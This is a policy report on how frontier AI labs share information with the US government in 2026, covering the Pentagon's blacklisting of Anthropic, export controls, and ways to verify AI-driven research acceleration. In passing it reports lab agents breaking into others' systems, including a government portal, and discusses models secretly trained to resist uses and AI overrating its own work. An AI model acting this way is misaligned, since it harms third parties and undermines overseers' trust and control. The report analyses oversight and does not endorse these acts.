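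Several US federal laws protect whistleblowers in particular cases. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements did this. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI employees specifically, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

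Suppose a researcher believes her lab will have a far stronger model by spring and that its executives are letting officials think otherwise. She can report a possible crime if the executives have lied to an agency, but she may have no protection if they have only stayed silent and she can't point to a specific danger. She should talk to her own lawyer before she contacts anyone. None of these laws allow her to give classified information to a journalist.

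Labs should tell employees in writing which agencies they may contact without permission. A lab that does this is less likely to learn about a problem from the press, and avoids confidentiality terms that a court might refuse to enforce.

### A decision table

When the law leaves the choice to the lab, a good test is whether someone outside the lab could use the information to prevent harm. If so, the lab should usually share it early, even in rough form. If the information would mainly satisfy an official's curiosity, the lab can weigh the value of a better relationship against the risk of a leak.

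| Situation | Must the lab tell anyone? | Could officials compel it? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official asks about an unreleased model | Not in Washington; the EU may be owed a notification | Yes, with a valid subpoena or survey | Answer truthfully or give the usual refusal |
| Members of Congress send a letter | No | Yes, if a committee issues a subpoena | Preserve the documents and offer a limited answer |
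| Thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt | The EU, if the lab signed the code; investors, if it is listed and the theft is material | Yes, in a criminal investigation | Call the FBI |
| A test agent breaks into someone else's system | Often no, but local law may differ | Yes, if investigators suspect a crime | Tell the victim within a day or two |
| Tests find a dangerous new ability in an internal model | California, in the next risk summary, if the lab assesses the risk as catastrophic | Yes, with a valid subpoena or survey | Tell CAISI before more staff use the model |
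| Researchers find a much better training method | No, though the EU may later request documents | Possibly, after a legal fight over detail | Keep it secret |
| AI agents take over much of the lab's research | No US agency, unless the lab also finds a catastrophic risk | Yes, with a valid subpoena or survey | Give a few officials a dated estimate |
| The lab learns that something it told an agency was wrong | Sometimes, depending on the contract or law involved | Yes | Correct it in writing before anyone relies on it again |

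## When the government puts pressure on a partner

A lab can lawfully refuse an agency's request and still be penalized for refusing, because the departments that want its cooperation have other powers over it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which buys AI and can blacklist suppliers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. In the first half of 2026, both departments used those powers against Anthropic, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model.

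### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier when the Pentagon asked it in fall 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions after the request but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

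On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that it was too dangerous to use, while forcing it to supply Claude implied that the government needed it.

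Dario Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal designation came on March 3 and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. On March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

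The Pentagon had invoked two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on defense purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: blocks the government's actions for now | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
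| Main ruling | August 27: the actions were unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What came next | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, but Lin found nothing to suggest the company would sabotage its own product.

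The Washington appeals court deferred far more to the Pentagon and upheld its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the court's holding that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

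The Pentagon has good reason to worry that a supplier opposed to some military uses could secretly train its next model to resist them, and that testers might miss the change. But any AI supplier could do that, so the risk is a weak reason to single out one company, and a weaker one to ban contractors from unrelated business with it.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. The government made that point after losing in San Francisco, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The second designation still limits the use of Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon. The full appeals court hadn't decided by November 20 whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that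 favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What happened to the liaison with Anthropic

Some of the cooperation continued, including the Mythos briefings. The government didn't dispute that Anthropic later gave government partners access to the model. In her August ruling, Lin also cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. Anthropic signed the White House accord in September, four days after it lost in Washington.

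Other contacts stopped for a while. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, told staff to block Anthropic's tools, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. These instructions stopped agencies from using Claude but did not forbid officials from talking to the company. Lin's first ruling blocked the ban 27 days after Trump announced it.

The September advisory on Chinese distillation lists Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, so the NSA, CISA and the FBI were still receiving information about attacks on Claude months after the designation. Some of it may have come from public accusations. There is no comparable public evidence that agencies privately warned Anthropic about foreign spies during the dispute, but neither side usually publicizes such warnings.

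Officials therefore kept learning about Anthropic's models, and using them, while the Pentagon called the company a threat. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic kept receiving as much in return.

### NSPM-11, section 3(b)

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, three months after the designation. Under section 3(b), any company could face a similar penalty. The section requires the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a lab that sells only through a cloud company isn't exempt.

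The policy against suppliers that could disable or secretly modify a military AI system closely matches what Michael had accused Anthropic of. Another policy opposes "ideological bias" in national security AI, a term an official could interpret very broadly. The text doesn't define a pattern or give the company a hearing.

The White House memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing and "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible grounds for a temporary exception, so an agency could stop buying from a lab but keep testing its models.

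The threat-intelligence exception offers limited protection. A lab doesn't need a contract to call the FBI or file a report with CISA, and section 3(b) doesn't apply to either. The exception matters where liaison depends on government work, as it does for the NSA's free services to defense contractors and often for a facility clearance. In those cases the agency decides whether to continue the relationship, and the lab has no right to an exception. Agency heads must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public.

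### The June export controls

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. The controls formally applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each customer's nationality. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned on July 1.

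News reports attributed the decision to security fears. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had done no preparatory work and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reported. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress paper, strongly criticizes the administration but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

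Anthropic had been unusually open with officials about what its Mythos models could do. The controls may have had nothing to do with that openness, since the company had published its most alarming results anyway. But an executive at another lab could easily conclude that Anthropic was the first to lose its product because it had been the first to warn Washington.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

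Two weeks later, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. The company hadn't intended to restrict the release. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI paused at the White House's request and consulted the White House's science policy and cybersecurity offices.

On June 26 OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman introduced the change on social media with the words "Bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public got the model the next day.

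No public document shows that anyone threatened OpenAI. It would hardly have been necessary, because Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI agreed.

### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in practice

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now decides which models need review, who gets them early and, at least for GPT-5.6, when the public can have them. What happened to Anthropic may discourage other companies from refusing.

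People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology group, calls the June executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, before either intervention.

The administration says the system is voluntary. The June order disclaims mandatory licensing, OpenAI agreed to the delay, and companies accepted the early-access framework in August. The administration also has a good legal argument. Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any permit scheme without a basis in statute, so a lab could refuse and expect to win.

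Winning in court takes time, however. Anthropic waited almost four weeks for its first ruling and six months for the main one, and it told the court that the Pentagon's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Even a month's delay hurts a lab when competitors release new models every few weeks. A lab might also lose a challenge to export controls, because a statute authorizes them.

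"Voluntary" accurately describes the law, but it is a misleading description of the choice OpenAI faced in late June. The evidence for a permanent licensing system is weaker, because it rests mostly on two decisions made within two weeks, before the framework existed. A lab turning down a request and releasing its model without being punished would be useful evidence, but none appears to have tried.

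A real license would have some advantages for labs, since it would normally come with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal. By late June some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the June order contains most of what a workable system needs but faults it for not being mandatory. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review.

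### The worry that labs will say less

The Anthropic case gives labs reasons for caution. Amodei had emailed the Pentagon to explain why Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, based on how the models behaved and failed in tests. Officials should want labs to share this kind of information. Michael's memo also held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had "questioned" the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had made a comment to another supplier, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company didn't object.

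Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Both groups were defending public speech, but their argument applies at least as well to private briefings, where a lab can leave out a bad result without anyone noticing.

The benefits of candor are also uncertain. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what companies would get in return for letting the government test their models.

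Labs kept talking to the government despite the pressure. Anthropic briefed officials throughout the dispute, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 after seeing the export controls. The Pentagon also argued in court that it would have judged Anthropic the same risk if the company had refused its terms silently. If that is true, speaking up is less risky for a lab than turning down a contract.

Lin didn't believe the Pentagon's claim, and the timing supports her, since the threats began only after the argument became public. The continued meetings offer little reassurance, because a frightened lab would probably still attend every meeting but present less of substance.

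### The worry that they will become too close

A familiar danger is that agencies will be too lenient with their partners. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit. Agencies that test frontier models also want to use them, and an official who relies on Mythos to find flaws in government networks has a reason not to antagonize its maker. Labs edited a draft of the framework that covers their own models. No federal agency appears to have penalized OpenAI for its agents' break-ins, though California sued.

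The events of 2026 fit this theory badly, though. The government blacklisted one of its most capable suppliers and delayed a major release by another. OpenAI may also have faced no federal penalty simply because few federal rules apply.

The other worry is that labs will become instruments of the state. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that vets models before release can extract concessions from labs. Early concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech. Conner imagines officials secretly demanding changes to what a model may say, or giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

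During the contract dispute, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. If an agency can replace any lab that objects to a use, it will end up working with the labs that object least.

Defenders of the Pentagon would answer that elected officials and the courts should decide how the military uses its tools. Companies have long supplied armies without approving each operation, and Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the government. This answer is convincing for most purposes, but less so for domestic surveillance, where Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was never written to cover.

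The evidence is currently stronger for the fear that labs will say less, because a court has documented the punishment, although nobody can measure how much labs leave unsaid. Both problems can also affect the same lab, since a company that badly wants to please an agency may agree to everything the agency asks and still hide its own failures.

### Warning signs

A lab should worry when the official who receives its information also controls a penalty. Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk from Anthropic, but the man negotiating the contract did it instead. A lab that sees one official taking on both roles can ask to deal with someone else on security matters.

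Another bad sign is a change in the government's reasons. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and argued instead that future updates posed a risk. A justification dated after the decision can be just as revealing. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's memo justifying it was dated the following Monday.

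Officials sometimes apply pressure through a friendly request. The lab should ask which law the official is relying on, what happens if it declines, and when the restriction will end. If nobody will answer in writing, the lab should keep its own dated note of the conversation. It should also check whether agencies still send it warnings as often as they did before the disagreement.

The lab can also look in its own behavior for signs that the channel is already getting worse, such as staff deleting failed tests from briefing slides because of how officials might react.

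Legislators can't see most of this, but they can ask for records:

- **Notices to Congress.** The law required Hegseth to explain the Anthropic designation to congressional committees. His letters didn't describe any milder measures the Pentagon had considered.
- **Exceptions under section 3(b).** A committee can ask how many contracts agencies have ended, how many exceptions they have granted, and whether any were for threat intelligence.
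- **Similar models, different treatment.** If two models score about the same on hacking tests and only one faces restrictions, officials should be able to explain why.
- **Tests that never change anything.** An agency that has reviewed a dozen models without asking for a single fix may have become too comfortable with the labs.
- **Requests about what a model says.** A request to make a model refuse to write malware has an obvious security purpose. A request to change how it answers questions about the president does not, and a committee should want to know who made it.

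## Checking how much a government has learned

An inspector or legislator can judge these channels by choosing a few things the government needs to know, then checking what officials knew about each one on a given date.

### A method

The questions should be ones whose answers would change what somebody does. A reasonable minimum is four: how capable each lab's best unreleased model is, how much of the lab's research AI now does, how secure the weights are, and what has gone wrong.

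For each question, the inspector asks the agency for its latest written answer and notes which channel it came through, how well anyone checked it, and how long the lab knew it before officials did. Officials may only have heard the answer from an executive, or they may have seen the records behind it or tested it themselves.

The inspector should ask what the government knew on a past date, such as August 31, rather than what it knows today, because an official who doesn't know today's answer can phone the lab before replying. The inspector should also ask the lab the same questions. If the lab's policy chief remembers telling the Treasury something that nobody there wrote down, the government hasn't really learned it.

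The table shows roughly the best that the existing channels could do.

| Question | Likeliest channel | Can officials check the answer? | How late it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the best unreleased model? | Testing by CAISI or under the June 2026 order | They can test the model they get, but can't tell whether it is the lab's best | Often weeks or months after training; never, if the lab doesn't offer the model |
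| How much research does AI now do? | Capability briefings | Not without the lab's internal records | Whenever the lab chooses |
| How secure are the weights? | Joint red-team exercises under NSPM-11 | Partly; a successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove there are none | At once, though the answer goes out of date as the lab changes its systems |
| What has gone wrong? | Reports to the SI Force, the FBI or the victim | They can check a reported incident against logs, but can't easily find an unreported one | 83 days, when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal |

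Labs gave the best-documented answer to the first question to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. No agency is publicly known to have examined four labs' best internal models in the same month, and an inspector should ask whether any has.

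The last question is also hard to answer because a lab may not know what has gone wrong. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to people, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A lab could therefore report every incident its staff know about and still miss a serious one. Officials should ask how many incidents the lab has found and how many of the flagged records a person reads.

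### How fast is AI speeding up research inside labs?

Testing the current model won't show a government how much AI is speeding up AI development, which affects how soon the next model will arrive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show this either, and that it takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published such evidence in the fall of 2026:

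| Measure | Earlier | Later | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | September 17 |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without human help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | November 18 |
| The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | November 18 |
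| Agents' working time at OpenAI for each day of human research work | Under one workday (before June) | 3.1 workdays (mid-August) | September 6 |

IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

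For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier estimated how long each agent's task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had completed it. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports October success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

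Researchers also decide which tasks to give agents. The success rate will understate progress if they assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

None of these figures measures the speed of research. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. If the tasks had to happen one after another, a project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that OpenAI's 3.1 workdays don't mean 3.1 times as much research. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

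Experts disagree widely about how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up research overall. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted that as roughly a fortyfold gain in the speed of people's work, and guessed that a fivefold gain would be enough. An official who heard only that staff were four times as productive could conclude that research had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly doubled.

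The most direct answer comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That estimate may already be out of date. Claude's share of the work grew so quickly that an official who relied on the February figure in August would have thought AI led almost none of Anthropic's research.

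Officials could check Anthropic's 26% figure without learning any training methods. They could pick 200 of the 15,000 tasks at random and ask the people who did the work how much of it Claude had led. If each task counts equally, about 52 should qualify, give or take 12. If only 20 do, Claude's ratings of its own contribution are too high. METR's own assessment of how much AI sped up research at Anthropic in October 2026 is a good starting point for officials.

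No public record shows that any agency received these figures through a liaison channel before the labs published them. Accounts of the spring and summer briefings mention hacking, infrastructure, chips and distillation, but not how much research was being done by AI. Executives could have mentioned the figures in a closed meeting, so their absence from the public record is only moderate evidence that officials didn't know them.

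METR is again the first outsider known to have seen non-public evidence. By May it had reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An inspector could reasonably ask why no agency is known to have requested the same material.

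OpenAI also published figures that officials would have struggled to guess. In August it restricted work on its new Astra model, and over the following week the computing power used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving work to other models. Officials who heard only that OpenAI had restricted its best model might have assumed that its research had slowed a lot.

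### Keeping the exchange voluntary

The best argument for leaving things as they are is that labs have already disclosed more than US law requires. OpenAI published its first figures on September 6, and Anthropic followed eleven days later. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good practice pressures its rivals to do the same.

The measures are also new, and OpenAI describes its own as preliminary. A law written in early 2026 might have required labs to count lines of AI-written code, which is easy to do but hard to interpret. Labs that report voluntarily can drop a bad measure the following month. They may also be more willing to share a rough or embarrassing number if no regulator can use it against them.

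But a lab that chooses its own measure can pick a flattering one, or stop publishing when the results are bad. Anthropic reported how much of the work AI leads and OpenAI reported how often its agents succeed, so nobody can tell from those figures which company is further along. The labs' motives for publishing are also mixed, since investors may well like to hear that a company's product is speeding up its own research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was writing about how to govern the industry.

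### Requiring reports

A law could require every lab to answer the same question for the same month. A lab that didn't answer would then be breaking the law, and officials could see a trend. OpenAI wants the law to make frontier companies publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. A company that already publishes these numbers would give up little under such a law, while its less open rivals would have to start publishing them.

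*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends a middle course modeled on California's SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check that evidence. The report argues that acting too early can lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed, and that disclosure gives lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic.

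A required report needs checking because it is still the lab's own account. If a high number brought new restrictions, a lab would have a strong incentive to describe a task that Claude had led as one on which Claude had only collaborated.

The most serious objection to mandatory reports is that, like models stored for government testing, they would attract spies. A foreign service that now has to break into several labs could break into one agency instead. In January 2024, for example, hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but it had to warn the plants that data might have been stolen.

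The risk depends heavily on what the reports contain. A thief would gain little from learning that AI leads 26% of a lab's research, a figure that is already public, but a list of gaps in the defenses around a lab's weights could help a thief steal them. The government could therefore collect a few numbers and dates, and send officials to read the security details at the lab without taking copies.

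### Putting evaluators inside labs

The third option is to have outsiders work inside the lab. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace.

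Evaluators like these could largely solve the problems of checking and delay. They could read the records behind a number, and they would be in the building when something went wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work for a living, but its point about timing is sound. The most sensitive documents can also stay at the lab, although foreign intelligence services would have reason to recruit evaluators who know the lab's secrets.

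Six METR employees are using company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its findings, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive ones.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) welcomes the choices but finds the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

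Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

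Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. The labs' evaluators mostly write for the public or the company. The published terms don't provide for them to report to an agency, so officials may learn no more than any other reader of a redacted report. A law could fix this by giving an agency the full version or by stationing federal employees in the labs. Even that may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had spotted weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

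The best arrangement would probably combine a few required numbers with government evaluators who can check them inside the lab. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation because, as he and Horowitz write, a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it".

Congress may not act soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats have called for legislation and will take control of both chambers in January, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says the White House might resist it.

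In the meantime, officials can ask every lab for the same two numbers each month: the share of its research that AI leads, and its best estimate of how much faster that research is going. They can also ask for the passages that labs removed from their evaluators' reports. If a lab refuses, the agency should record the date and the reason, so that an inspector can tell whether the lab declined to answer or the agency never asked.
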